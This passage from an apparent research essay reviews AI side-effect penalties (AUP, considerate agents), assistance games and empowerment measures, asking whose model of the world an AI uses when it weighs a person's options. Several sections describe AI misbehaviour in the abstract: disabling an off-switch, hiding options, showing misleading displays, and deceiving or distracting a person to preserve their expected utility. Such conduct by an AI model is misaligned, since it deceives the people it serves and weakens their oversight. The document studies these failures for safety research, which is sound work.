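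The first experiments used five small grid worlds, with auxiliary rewards that gave each state a random value between 0 and 1. The table compares AUP with an ordinary learner and with relative reachability, an earlier method by Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an AI for making states harder for the AI to reach.

| What the AI should avoid | Ordinary learner | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
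| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a pacing person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also penalised gains. They regard it as a special case of AUP, and like AUP, it measures the AI's own ability. A version of AUP without planning failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead and missed the effect of a shutdown two steps away. AUP used thirty random rewards by default, but five were enough to prevent side effects, which supports the claim that abilities to pursue different goals are correlated.

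The people in these grids have no goals or abilities. The pacing person vanishes on contact, and the AI avoids touching them for much the same reason it avoids wedging the crate, since either would permanently put many states out of its reach. Testing whether a person's abilities change along with the AI's would require a grid where the person has abilities.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The AI earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and its side-effect score measured how much it disturbed green cells that the reward ignored. They used a single auxiliary reward. The AI first explored at random, then a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into one number, which became the auxiliary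 reward.

Across four tasks, AUP's side-effect score was between 28 and about 75 percent of the score for the same learning algorithm without a penalty. On the hardest task, where new cells kept appearing at random, AUP had 39 percent of the unpenalized algorithm's side effects and earned 11 percent more reward. It earned less reward on one of the other tasks, and with a large enough λ the AI stopped moving. These were good results for a method with no information about green cells. But the green cells represent things people value rather than people who act, and the paper states that it does not "assume nor model the presence of another agent".

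### Impact as people feel it

Turner's blog series *Reframing Impact*, written under the name TurnTrout, uses "ability" in a different sense. It defines impact as a change in someone's ability to get what they want. Losing your keys hardly changes the world, but it has an impact on you because it changes what you can do.

This ability could be what the person can really do or what they believe they can do. In the discussion under *Attainable Utility Theory*, Turner says that people feel an impact when they revise their own estimate of how far they can achieve their goals. In his example, someone in a maze can no longer reach their target tile, but this feels like a setback only once they understand the rules well enough to realise what has happened. A note to *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* calls both impact and probability "subjectively objective". Presumably this means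 that impact depends on what the person knows, but isn't arbitrary given that knowledge.

By this account, someone who is asleep when the AI shuts the kitchen door feels no impact until they try to get in, while someone who is falsely told that the door is shut feels an impact immediately.

Defining impact by the utility people expect to attain is fine as a description of a feeling, but it would make a bad objective. In the comments on TurnTrout (2019), *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, johnswentworth asks whether an AI should conserve the utility people expect or the utility they would really get. An AI that conserves what people expect has a reason to deceive them. Turner agrees and adds the case of a person who is about to realise that they are driving towards a cliff. The realisation would lower their estimate of what they can attain, so the AI distracts them. He says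 the formalism isn't ready to serve as an explicit objective and calls the theory "descriptive".

The posts use the person's beliefs to explain impact, while the AUP method uses the AI's own abilities to limit it. The reason for the switch is partly practical. Another commenter, riceissa, objects that an AI would need a detailed understanding of people's values and concepts to measure its impact on them. TurnTrout replies that inferring this directly does seem hard, "so maybe we shouldn't do that". A third commenter, Matthew Barnett, thinks the difficulty is smaller than it looks, because slightly wrong auxiliary rewards may do little harm where a slightly wrong main objective could be disastrous. He may well be right about rewards, but that doesn't help with the door, where the rewards are fine and the problem is that the formula uses the AI's abilities instead of the person's.

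### Scoring other agents' abilities

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, put other agents into the formula directly. In their set-up the AI finishes its task first and the others act afterwards. When the AI reaches a final state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Each V is a value function that gives the return another agent can expect from a state. P(V) is the probability that V is the right one, and the "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much weight the AI gives to other agents' expected returns. Those agents' abilities can differ from the AI's. In the kitchen door example, the person's V would drop when the door shuts, and the AI would be penalized.

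They compared this with a method based on later work by Krakovna and colleagues, in which the AI considers future tasks but always as if it would carry them out itself. The two methods used the same formula and differed only in whose value functions they used. In each cell of the table, the first entry is the number of extra steps the AI took and the second is the number the next agent needed.

| Kitchen task | No concern for later tasks | AI's own abilities scored | Next agent's abilities scored |
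|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, can't finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, can't finish | 1, can't finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, can't finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, the AI has to close the fridge so that the remaining food doesn't spoil. The AI and the next agent have the same abilities, so it makes no difference whose abilities the AI scores. In the peanut task, the next agent has an allergy and the AI doesn't. The next agent needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps, but an AI that imagines itself as the next cook only wipes it down, which takes one. In the salt task, the AI is tall and may put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter agent needs an extra step to get it. In the last task, the AI turns on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next agent two steps.

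Of the experiments here, this one is the closest to the door example. It shows that scoring the AI's own abilities causes a real problem, at least in tiny kitchens where the AI knows the next agent's value function for certain. The method that did worse wasn't AUP, but it also scores the AI's own abilities.

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021, preprint) changes whose abilities count, but it is less clear whose dynamics it uses. The paper defines a value function as the actual average return an agent gets by following its policy in the environment, which depends on the true dynamics and the other agent's habits. If the next cook wrongly believes that the salt is in the drawer, their value function would be low because they would waste time looking there. But the paper also uses optimal value functions, which assume that the other agent makes no mistakes. In practice,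 the AI uses whatever functions the designers supply. The paper suggests getting them from observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but leaves open how to do this realistically. A simulation would contain the designers' dynamics, whereas a survey might well collect people's beliefs.

Another version counts options in a technical sense, as skills that an agent can start only from certain states. In one experiment, five agents may later need a key to collect a package, and the AI can leave the key in one of three places. With α₂ = 1 it picks the nearest, a room that only two agents can enter. With α₂ = 5 it picks a room open to four, and with α₂ = 25 it walks all the way to the common area, which everyone can use. An option counts as available if the agent can go where the key is, even if the agent doesn't know where that is. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) repeat both versions in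 *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* and note that they do not explicitly model human actions, which leaves no way to represent what a person thinks an action would do. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) addresses side effects on what others believe.

In these worlds, a little concern for the other agent can be enough to change what an agent does. In a test from the preprint, two agents share a workshop with a single key, and the second loses 90 points if the first leaves with it. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key, so it returns it once α₂ exceeds 1/90. When α₂ exceeds 1, it lets the second agent use the key first, which doesn't improve the total.

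Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman's *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) falls between the two approaches. The AI estimates another agent's value by working out what reward it would get in that agent's place. This would catch some harms that AUP misses, such as blocking someone's path. It would still miss the shut door, because the AI could turn the handle if it were in the person's place.

### Overseers in place of Q-values

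The newest descendant of AUP drops the AI's Q-values altogether. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace them with scores from a group of overseers, which might be smaller AI models, safety checks or anything else that outputs a number:

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀) |

Here qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious default action. The AI picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own score for the action. Instead of fixing λ in advance, the method adjusts it after every step:

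λ_new = λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss measures how bad the last action was, α is the loss rate the designers will tolerate, and η is the step size. Caution therefore rises after a bad outcome and falls after good ones. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rate of bad outcomes stayed close to the target.

The penalty no longer depends on the AI's abilities, but it doesn't have to depend on the person's either. An overseer who computes the person's attainable utility would object strongly to the shut door, while one who checks only whether the AI can undo its action would hardly object. If every overseer gives shutting the door the same score as leaving it open, Δ is zero and no value of λ will stop the AI from shutting it. Overman and Bayati's guarantee excludes this case by assuming that every action except the default has a penalty above zero. If the penalty is tiny, λ can rise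 until the AI leaves the door open, provided that someone records the person's exclusion as a loss. But the same λ applies to everything else the AI does, including any action that the overseers score differently from the default because it helps.

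## What do assistance games assume the two players know?

An assistance game includes the person as a player, so the AI has to account for a door that only the AI can open. If the person might want to be in the kitchen, shutting the door lowers the expected reward, which both players share. But the standard game assumes that both players have the same world model and that the AI is uncertain only about what the person wants.

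### One private fact

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game by these parts:

- S, the set of world states
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the person and to the AI
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the dynamics
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters θ, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward for each value of θ
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each starting state and parameter
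- γ, the discount factor

The initial state s₀ and the reward parameters θ are first drawn from P₀. Only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. A solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected discounted reward, assuming the players can coordinate perfectly before the person sees θ.

Both players plan with the same transition function T and initial distribution P₀. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reward parameter θ "the only private information". The game therefore can't represent a player who believes that 724 opens a door when the code is 427.

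The assumption makes the game far easier to solve. When two cooperating players each have private observations, general algorithms need time that grows doubly exponentially. If only θ is private, the game reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker, and the AI only has to track the current state and the probability of each θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cuts the computation by a further exponential factor, using a method that relies on the person being a "full information agent".

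An example from the 2016 paper shows how much the players use their shared knowledge. A person makes two office items, each either a paperclip worth θ or a staple worth 1 − θ. The AI then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. But the AI would then make 90 more staples, for a total value of 46.92. If the person makes one of each, the AI makes 50 of each and the total value is 51. In the optimal solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

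Suppose, in a variation not in the paper, that the person thinks the AI can also make only two items. Two staples then look better (2.04 in total, against 2.00), so the person makes those. The AI assumes the person knew about the 90 and concludes that θ is below 0.45. This rules out the true value, because the game doesn't allow for the person's mistake about the dynamics.

### The same assumption in 2026

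The definition has hardly changed in ten years. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use the same components and write that, "following the assistance game literature", both players know P₀. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the players interact over many rounds, and the assistant again can't see the preference.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study a robot that helps someone build a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. For shape A, both remaining blocks go at the side. For shape B, one goes at the side and one on top, in either order. The person moves next, and the robot places the last block.

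If the robot assumes that the person isn't trying to signal anything, a block at the side raises its probability that the person wants A from b to at most 2b/(1 + b). When b is below 1/3, this is still below one half, so the robot puts the last block on top and builds B. Someone who wants A has no move that prevents this. The proposed robot instead assumes that people choose moves to be understood, so it takes a block at the side to mean A and a block on top to mean B. Signaling this way has no downside, because a person who wants B can just as well start on top.

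Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this strategy "maximally empowering" because the person can convey and achieve any goal. This is true if the person knows how the robot will interpret each move. Someone who wants B but doesn't know this might start at the side half the time, and the robot would then build A. With b below 1/3, the older robot would have built B every time. They argue that the new robot gives people more control even if it is wrong about whether they mean to signal, because it responds more to what they do. But the robot can respond strongly in a way the person didn't expect, and the block example doesn't test this with real people.

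### Options as a means to reward

In the AI's model, the keypad door provides 1 bit of empowerment whether or not the person wants to go in. In an assistance game, being able to open the door is worth only the reward it is expected to bring. An AI that is unsure whether the person wants to go in has a reason to keep the door usable until it learns more. Once it is certain that they want to stay out, it has no reason not to weld the door shut. The person's options are therefore safest while the AI is uncertain about θ. If the AI is confident but wrong about θ, it can remove options that it would have protected under a goal-free measure.

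### When the players see different things

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) relaxes part of the assumption. It gives each player a separate set of possible observations and adds a function O(oᴴ, oᴬ | s′, aᴴ, aᴬ) for the probability of what each player sees after each step. The person and the AI may now each know things about the state that the other doesn't, but the game still has one T and one P₀.

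This is enough to describe a person who doesn't know the door code. The code becomes part of the state, P₀ gives each of the 1,000 codes the same probability, and only the AI sees which one is right. If the person wants to get in and can enter one code, telling them the code raises their chance of getting in from 1/1,000 to 1. This gives the AI a reason to tell them, which it doesn't have when it counts their options in its own model.

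But the game can't represent the person who is wrongly sure of 724. Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows the game and the AI's policy can form calibrated beliefs, so that what they think is 90 percent likely happens 90 percent of the time. Such a person can be unlucky, but they can't be certain of something false, even when the AI hides things from them. The paper therefore uses the term "interference" instead of "deception".

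### When a helpful AI hides information

An action interferes with the person's observations if the AI could have taken another action that gave the person more information, with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. Here, one signal gives more information than another if someone could produce the second from the first, by dropping details or adding noise, without knowing the state.

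Often the AI has no reason to interfere. In one example, it installs software, which works half the time, and chooses whether to switch on a log of the result. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without the log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so they don't run it and get 0. With the log, they run it only after a success and average 0.5, so the optimal AI switches the log on. Emmons and colleagues prove that whenever the AI has no private information, that is, whenever the person's observations determine the AI's, at least one optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions.

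But if the AI has private information, it may need to interfere with what the person sees. Suppose a person asks for a list of the available versions of a software package, and only the AI knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system. The AI can't send messages, but it can remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones, and every optimal pair of policies in this game requires such interference. A free and unlimited channel from the AI to the person removes the need for it. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this would be enough in practice, since messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

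The AI may also interfere to find out what the person wants. In another example, a person picks one of two computers, and later the AI picks one for them. The first choice is worth at most 1 and the second is worth 10. The person cares strongly about whether a computer is built for graphics chips, but neither computer on offer is. If the person simply picks their favourite, the AI does best by making one computer look like a graphics machine and watching what they choose. The AI still has this incentive if it can send messages or has no private information, but not if both players can send messages or if the person is willing to use their choice as a code. A person who takes the display at face value believes something false, so the claim that interference leaves beliefs calibrated depends heavily on the person knowing the AI's policy.

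In their simplest example, a person who makes mistakes has to choose between two flags (settings for a command). One is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal chance. The AI can show the person the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that only identifies the better flag. The person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so they choose the better flag with probability e^d / (e^d + 1), where d is the expected difference in value between the flags. With the summary, d is always 4.

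| What the person has read | Difference d | Chance of choosing the worse flag | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.93 |
| Manual, when the better flag is worth 7 | 7 | 0.1% | 6.99 |
| Manual, when the better flag is worth 1 | 1 | 26.9% | 0.73 |

The manual averages 3.86, slightly less than the summary, so the AI withholds it. Neither player has private information in this case. For any β, Emmons and colleagues can construct a game in which the AI has to interfere. In this game, though, the AI should give a more careless person the manual, because at β = 0.5 the manual averages 3.71 and the summary 3.52.

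In the calculation, the simulated person reads both texts perfectly and makes more mistakes with the manual only because they sometimes learn that little is at stake. This differs from the paper's explanation of the example, which is that the manual is long and easy to misread. Whether real people choose better with the summary is a separate question that the paper leaves to future tests with people.

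### Why free information can seem to hurt

In decision theory, free information never makes a single decision-maker worse off on average, because they can ignore it. The shortened list of software versions seems to contradict this, since the person does better with fewer entries.

The resolution is to look at the AI's whole policy, not just one action. Someone who doesn't know why entries are missing learns less from the short list than from the full one. But someone who knows that the AI removes exactly the incompatible versions can learn from the short list which versions are compatible, which they couldn't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies in which the AI's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. In the proof, the AI can switch to a more informative policy while the person ignores the extra detail, so everyone's actions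 stay the same.

The proof assumes that the person responds optimally. Someone who always picks their favourite computer doesn't respond optimally, and neither does the Boltzmann-rational reader of the manual, who can't ignore information that little is at stake. In both examples, the AI's policy as a whole does interfere.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding things has a downside. There are five products, each worth the sum of two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product, and the AI sees the second number for some of them. The AI hides up to four products, and the person chooses among the rest with Boltzmann noise, based only on the first numbers.

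When the AI knew two of its numbers and the person chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four of the five products, in effect making the choice itself. By calculation, hiding four yields 1.21 on average, compared with 1.00 for a random choice among all five. But a person who reliably picks the highest number they can see gets 1.33 with nothing hidden. In the simulations, hiding many products reduced the reward more as the person became more reliable, and the AI had more reason to hide some products as it knew more of its own numbers. When the AI had no private numbers, each extra product it hid lowered the reward. The game tests hiding products from a person who takes the display at face value and never asks why a product is missing.

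### Interpreting feedback from someone who is mistaken

Other work lets the person be wrong. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the AI's own model has separate parts for how the environment changes and how the person's mental state changes, including the limits on their thinking. The AI can then predict a choice that makes sense only given what the person believes. Calculating this prediction exactly is intractable because the AI would have to simulate the person's thinking.

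*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies a similar idea to people who rate an AI's behavior. Its example is a well-known case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes praised the hand when it was only in front of the ball. If the AI knows that they believed the hand was grasping the ball, it can treat the praise as praise for grasping.

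They describe behaviour by a set of features, such as "contains a security flaw". For each feature ω, let r(ω) be how much the person likes it. Then

true value of behaviour ξ = Σ λ(ξ, ω) r(ω)

score the person gives to observation o = Σ ε(o, ω) r(ω)

Here λ is how strongly the feature is really present and ε is how strongly the person believes it is present. The AI looks for values of r that reproduce the scores using ε, and then evaluates behaviour using λ.

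Suppose a person gives −5 for a security flaw and +1 for valid code, and two valid programs contain the same flaw. The person spots it in one program, which they score −4, and misses it in the other, which they score +1. An AI that knows which flaw they missed can explain both scores and recover the −5, but an AI that assumes they saw both flaws can't explain why the scores differ. If the person had missed every flaw, the scores would contain no information about how they value flaws, and an AI could end up with a reward function that favours them. Lang and Forré use a similar coding example to show that the person's true values can be recoverable even when they misjudge some of the programs.

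Their general result assumes that the AI knows λ, ε and all the scores. The AI can then determine the true values, up to changes to r that leave all the scores the same but alter the value of some behaviour. This ambiguity vanishes if the person's feature beliefs across all the observations span (in the sense of linear algebra) every combination of features that can really occur. Roughly, the person has to notice each kind of problem at least sometimes.

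Nobody has an exact model of another person's beliefs, so Lang and Forré also ask when a different model is good enough. The AI still recovers the true values exactly if its model can reproduce every pairing of true values and scores that the correct model allows, and if the model's own ambiguity is zero. The model's features can differ from the person's. The first condition holds if a single linear translation turns the model's features into the person's, both for what happened and for what the person believes happened.

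This condition is lenient in that nobody has to write down the translation. However, there is no guarantee yet for a model that only nearly meets it, and Lang and Forré have not run experiments. They propose using a large AI model's internal representations for λ. For ε, they suggest prompting the same model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They consider the step from λ to ε the most speculative part, since a model that imitates a person's answers may not represent the situation as that person does. The theory concerns beliefs about what the AI did, whereas counting a person's options would require that person's beliefs about what their own actions would do.

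### When the AI wrongly assumes a shared model

The person who wants to get in is sure that the code is 724, so they enter it, and the door stays shut. Suppose the AI knows that the code is 427 and assumes the person knows it too. It starts out thinking that the person is equally likely to want the door open or shut, and that they get a reward of 1 if the door ends up the way they want. If it models them as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its probability that they want to get in falls from 50 percent to about 4 percent after the first attempt, and to about 0.2 percent after a second attempt with 724. An AI that knew the person believed the code was 724 would conclude from the first attempt that they almost certainly want to get in.

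*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) described the general problem the same year that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the game. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. The paper treats the reward, the dynamics the person believes in and the real dynamics as separate unknowns, and warns that a wrong model of the dynamics can spoil the reward estimate. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), a standard method inferred incorrect rewards from misguided demonstrations, and using the dynamics the person believed in fixed this.

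Even small errors about the dynamics can matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if the AI assumes dynamics that differ at all from those behind the person's behaviour, which reflect what the person thinks their actions do, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5, a distance at which two reward functions are nearly unrelated. This holds whether the AI models the person as optimal or as Boltzmann-rational. By contrast, the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in β, so an AI can be wrong about how careless a person is and still infer the right goals.

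Even a tiny error can mislead the AI about what a person values. Suppose a person thinks a button wins or loses a game with equal chance, while the AI puts the chance of winning at 51 percent. The person values a win at 1,000 and a loss at −1,000, so they expect 0 from pressing the button and are indifferent between pressing it and not. By the AI's estimate, pressing it would be worth 20 to someone with those values. The AI sees that the person is indifferent and may conclude that they don't care about winning at all.

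The theorem is about the worst case, and the typical error may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate point out that an AI might avoid the problem by considering only a limited set of reward functions, as long as the set includes the true one. That could help against small errors like the one about the button. It wouldn't have helped at the keypad door, where the AI considered only two goals, one of them correct, and still settled on the wrong one.

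## What goes wrong when options are counted in the AI's model?

When a person is wrong about the world and the AI is right, the simplest solution seems to be for the AI to count the person's options in its own model and ignore theirs. Most of the empowerment-based assistants already use the AI's model of the dynamics, largely because their designers had a simulator or training data at hand. An argument for doing this deliberately, from a discussion on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, uses the example of a child at the top of a flight of stairs.

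### The child and the stair fence

One critic of AI that empowers people argued that giving people more power could be extremely bad, because those who use it wrongly may end up dead or maimed. Societies often restrict options for this reason, with fences by stairs, limits on the sale of some dangerous drugs, and electrical sockets that don't expose live wires.

The defender replied that such restrictions can increase empowerment. A fence that prevents death or disability can leave someone with more options in the long run, because both take so many away. Addiction is disempowering too, so a person may gain by committing in advance never to use a certain drug.

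The critic answered that this calculation needs a model of human irrationality, because a perfectly rational person wouldn't make major, easily avoidable mistakes and so wouldn't need the protection. The critic thought modelling irrationality was an ill-posed problem that contains most of the difficulty of aligning AI. It is unclear how designers would specify that the AI should empower people with "human-level rationality" and not ideal decision-makers.

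The defender denied that the AI needs to model irrationality at all. In the defender's view, a child who doesn't understand the fence has a "limited irrational world model", and computing the child's empowerment with that model would be a mistake. The AI should instead use its own, better model, which predicts that the child would get hurt without the fence, and put the fence up.

The defender is right that a child's false belief about stairs is no reason to leave the stairs open, but accurate dynamics aren't enough to get the fence built. Suppose a toddler on a landing can crawl into any of four rooms or over the edge of the stairs. Without a fence there are five possible outcomes, so classic empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. With a fence there are four, so it falls to 2 bits. Looking further ahead doesn't reverse the order, because without the fence the toddler can still do everything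 they could do with it by keeping away from the edge. Empowerment counts the drop as one more option, as it did for Salge and Polani's agent at the cliff, but that agent, unlike a toddler, could be trusted not to jump.

To justify the fence, the AI has to predict what the toddler will do. Suppose a fall leaves the toddler with 0 bits, and a toddler who doesn't fall is back on the landing the next day with the same choices. If the chance of a fall is p, the toddler can expect (1 − p) × 2.32 bits tomorrow without the fence and 2 bits with it, so the fence is better once p exceeds about 14 percent. A toddler who picks among the five directions at random falls 20 percent of the time and can expect only 1.86 bits without the fence. An adult who never falls has 2.32 bits without the fence, so adding it would reduce their options.

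Accidents are an exception, because even a perfectly rational person can gain from a fence if anyone might slip near the stairs. But the critic is right that the calculation needs a model of people's mistakes in the cases of the drug and the toddler who deliberately crawls over the edge. The defender's AI also has such a model, since it couldn't predict the injury without one, and the prediction may require some idea of what the child believes about stairs.

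This doesn't necessarily make the problem ill-posed. *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, describes a technique for modelling flawed decisions that matches or outperforms a popular alternative. Athul Paul Jacob, who led the work, says that an AI that has seen someone's past behaviour could step in when they are about to make a mistake, or adapt to their weaknesses. Working out what a person wants from flawed behaviour is harder, but the fence only requires a prediction.

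### Whose knowledge the golden rule uses

Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, makes a much longer case for this kind of AI. Knowledge, health and wealth help with almost any long-term goal, so he thinks a safe AI can simply empower people without a detailed model of what they value. The AI learns a powerful world model, uses it to predict possible futures, finds the person in each one and estimates how much power they have there, relying entirely on its own model.

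Cannell calls this a form of the golden rule, since the AI does what it would want done if it were the other agent and cared about the long term. The rule doesn't specify how much the AI would know in the other agent's place. The AI would want a fence if it were the toddler but kept its own knowledge of stairs, and it might well not want one if it had only the toddler's knowledge.

In comments elsewhere, Cannell writes that estimates of empowerment are "always relative to current knowledge" and require nothing like omniscience. He is describing how an animal or an infant judges its own options. In one of his examples, a cat that a dog once pinned down later enters a room, sees the dog, and quickly considers running to the table, jumping on the couch or hiding behind it. If the room also had an open window that the cat hadn't noticed, the cat would leave it out of its estimate, while an AI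 that knew about the window and was trying to empower the cat would include it.

### Options that a person can't find

Cannell gives an extreme example of an option that a person has in principle but can't use. Some strings of characters, short enough for anyone to send over the internet today, would give the sender control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but nobody can feasibly compute them. An AI that simply counts what a person's possible outputs could achieve would treat that fortune as being as accessible to them as the money in their bank account. Cannell suggests considering only outcomes that are realistically accessible, and he says in the comments that an AI would probably need to consider a person's "actual planning ability".

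That is a large concession, because it makes the count depend on how the person thinks. Cannell doesn't expect it to cause much trouble, since any powerful AI will have to solve the same problem to estimate its own options. But an AI that solves the problem for itself learns its own limits, and a plan within its reach may be far beyond the person's. If the AI applies its own limits to the person, it will credit them with more and more options they don't have as it gets better at planning.

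Logicians who study what agents can bring about, including Wojciech Jamroga, Wiebe van der Hoek and Pierre-Yves Schobbens, have precisely defined the difference between having an option and knowing how to take it. Suppose a person in a smoke-filled corridor reaches a fork and knows that one branch leads to an exit, but not which one. Let s be the real situation, in which the exit is on the left, and let t be any situation the person can't tell apart from s. So t is either s itself or the situation in which the exit is on the right.

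| Claim | What it requires | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| A winning action exists | Some action succeeds in s | True |
| The person knows that a winning action exists | For every t, some action succeeds in t | True |
| The person knows which action wins | Some action succeeds in every t | False |

The last two requirements differ only in the order of "some" and "every". Going left works in one situation and going right in the other, but no single action works in both. An AI that has the floor plan and counts the exit as an option has checked only the requirement in the top row, which is roughly what Schwarz calls effective ability. The requirement in the bottom row is close to what he calls transparent ability.

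The bottom row changes from false to true if the smoke is thin enough for the person to try the left branch, remember that it was a dead end and come back. The plan "left, then right if that fails" then succeeds in both situations. So the AI's count is not far wrong when mistakes do little harm and people can learn from them, but it is badly wrong when they get only one attempt, as with thick smoke or a keypad that locks after one code.

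The logic is also too strict for counting someone's options. Someone who is 95 percent sure that the exit is on the left doesn't know, in the logic's sense, which action will work, but will very probably get out. A useful count would have to include that probability.

A commenter on Cannell's essay describes a case where empowerment, as defined in the top row, is high but the person has nothing they would call control. The AI forces someone to sit in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. The person's empowerment is enormous because different actions lead to different futures. Even with only two keys and 20 presses, there would be 2²⁰ futures, or 20 bits. But a person who wanted one particular future and couldn't work out the cipher would get it about once in a million tries. Counting only what the person can plan would fix this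 case, because nobody can plan through a cipher they don't understand.

One defense of the AI's count is that ignorance doesn't remove an option. Political philosophers who try to measure freedom, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, face the same question. Suppose a guard leaves a cell unlocked, but the prisoner thinks it is locked and stays inside. One answer is that the prisoner is free to leave, because nothing would stop them if they pushed the door, and lacks only information. The opposite answer is that a freedom nobody could knowingly use isn't worth counting. The first answer has the advantage of separating what the guard did from what the prisoner believes, which matters for judging the guard.

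The view that ignorance leaves freedom intact works less well as the basis for an AI's objective. Locking an exit would lower the count of the person's options, but hanging a curtain over it would not, provided the person could still push through if they knew the exit was there. In the smoky corridor, the two are equally bad for the person. Designers who accept this view would therefore need a separate rule against hiding things.

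### No reason to mention it

An AI that counts people's options in its own model also has little reason to tell people about them, because it has already counted them. The defender in the stair-fence discussion expected instead that empowering people would probably include helping them predict the future better. That depends on the details of the measure.

Suppose a person indoors has two switches and will flip exactly one. One turns on a lamp in the garden, which they can't see from indoors, and the other does nothing. The AI knows which is which. It can measure the person's empowerment by what happens to the lamp, or by what reaches the person's eyes. (In this example they notice only the lamp or a screen, and not which switch is under their hand.)

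| What the AI does | Empowerment over the lamp | Empowerment over what the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Explains which switch works the lamp | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Shows the lamp on a screen | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Disconnects the lamp and shows on a screen which switch moved | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Explaining the switches changes neither number. Counting options by what the person senses gives the AI a reason to show them the result. This can help, because someone who sees the lamp stay dark can try the other switch next time. But counting this way gives the AI just as much reason to disconnect the lamp and show the person a picture of their choice.

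Cannell describes the same loophole. In a text-based world, a command that repeats whatever an agent types nearly maximises the agent's influence over what it reads, and a mirror has a similar effect in a three-dimensional world. He therefore prefers to measure influence over the state of the world, which closes the loophole but also removes the AI's reason to let the person see anything.

Effective empowerment, which Myers and colleagues use, depends on what the person really does, so an explanation can change it, and can even lower it. Suppose the person wants the lamp on and flips a switch at random because they don't know which one works. Their choice determines whether the lamp comes on, which it does half the time, so their effective empowerment over the lamp is 1 bit. Once the AI explains the switches, they flip the right one every time and effective empowerment falls to 0. An AI maximising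 effective empowerment over this single step would therefore do best not to explain. The explanation would not lower effective empowerment if the person's wishes varied, as in the keypad example.

Predicting behaviour gives the AI a better reason to speak, just as it gave it a reason to build the fence. In the smoky corridor, a person who guesses gets out only half the time, and if they die in the fire they have no options afterwards. An AI that looks ahead and predicts the guess should tell them to go left. The defender's expectation holds in emergencies like this, where ignorance would leave the person with fewer options later.

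Counting options in the AI's model fails when a person doesn't know about an option, because their ignorance doesn't lower the count. If someone doesn't know that their library lends telescopes, the AI still counts borrowing one as an option, since they could do it. The AI therefore never mentions the telescopes, and the person may go their whole life without using one.

A commenter on Cannell's essay wants the AI to ask before it helps, like Clippy, the old Microsoft Office assistant. This would fix part of the problem, because the AI would have to describe what it wants to do, and the person would hear about the options it proposes to add. But they still wouldn't hear about the telescope, because it was already there.

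### When the AI is the one who is wrong

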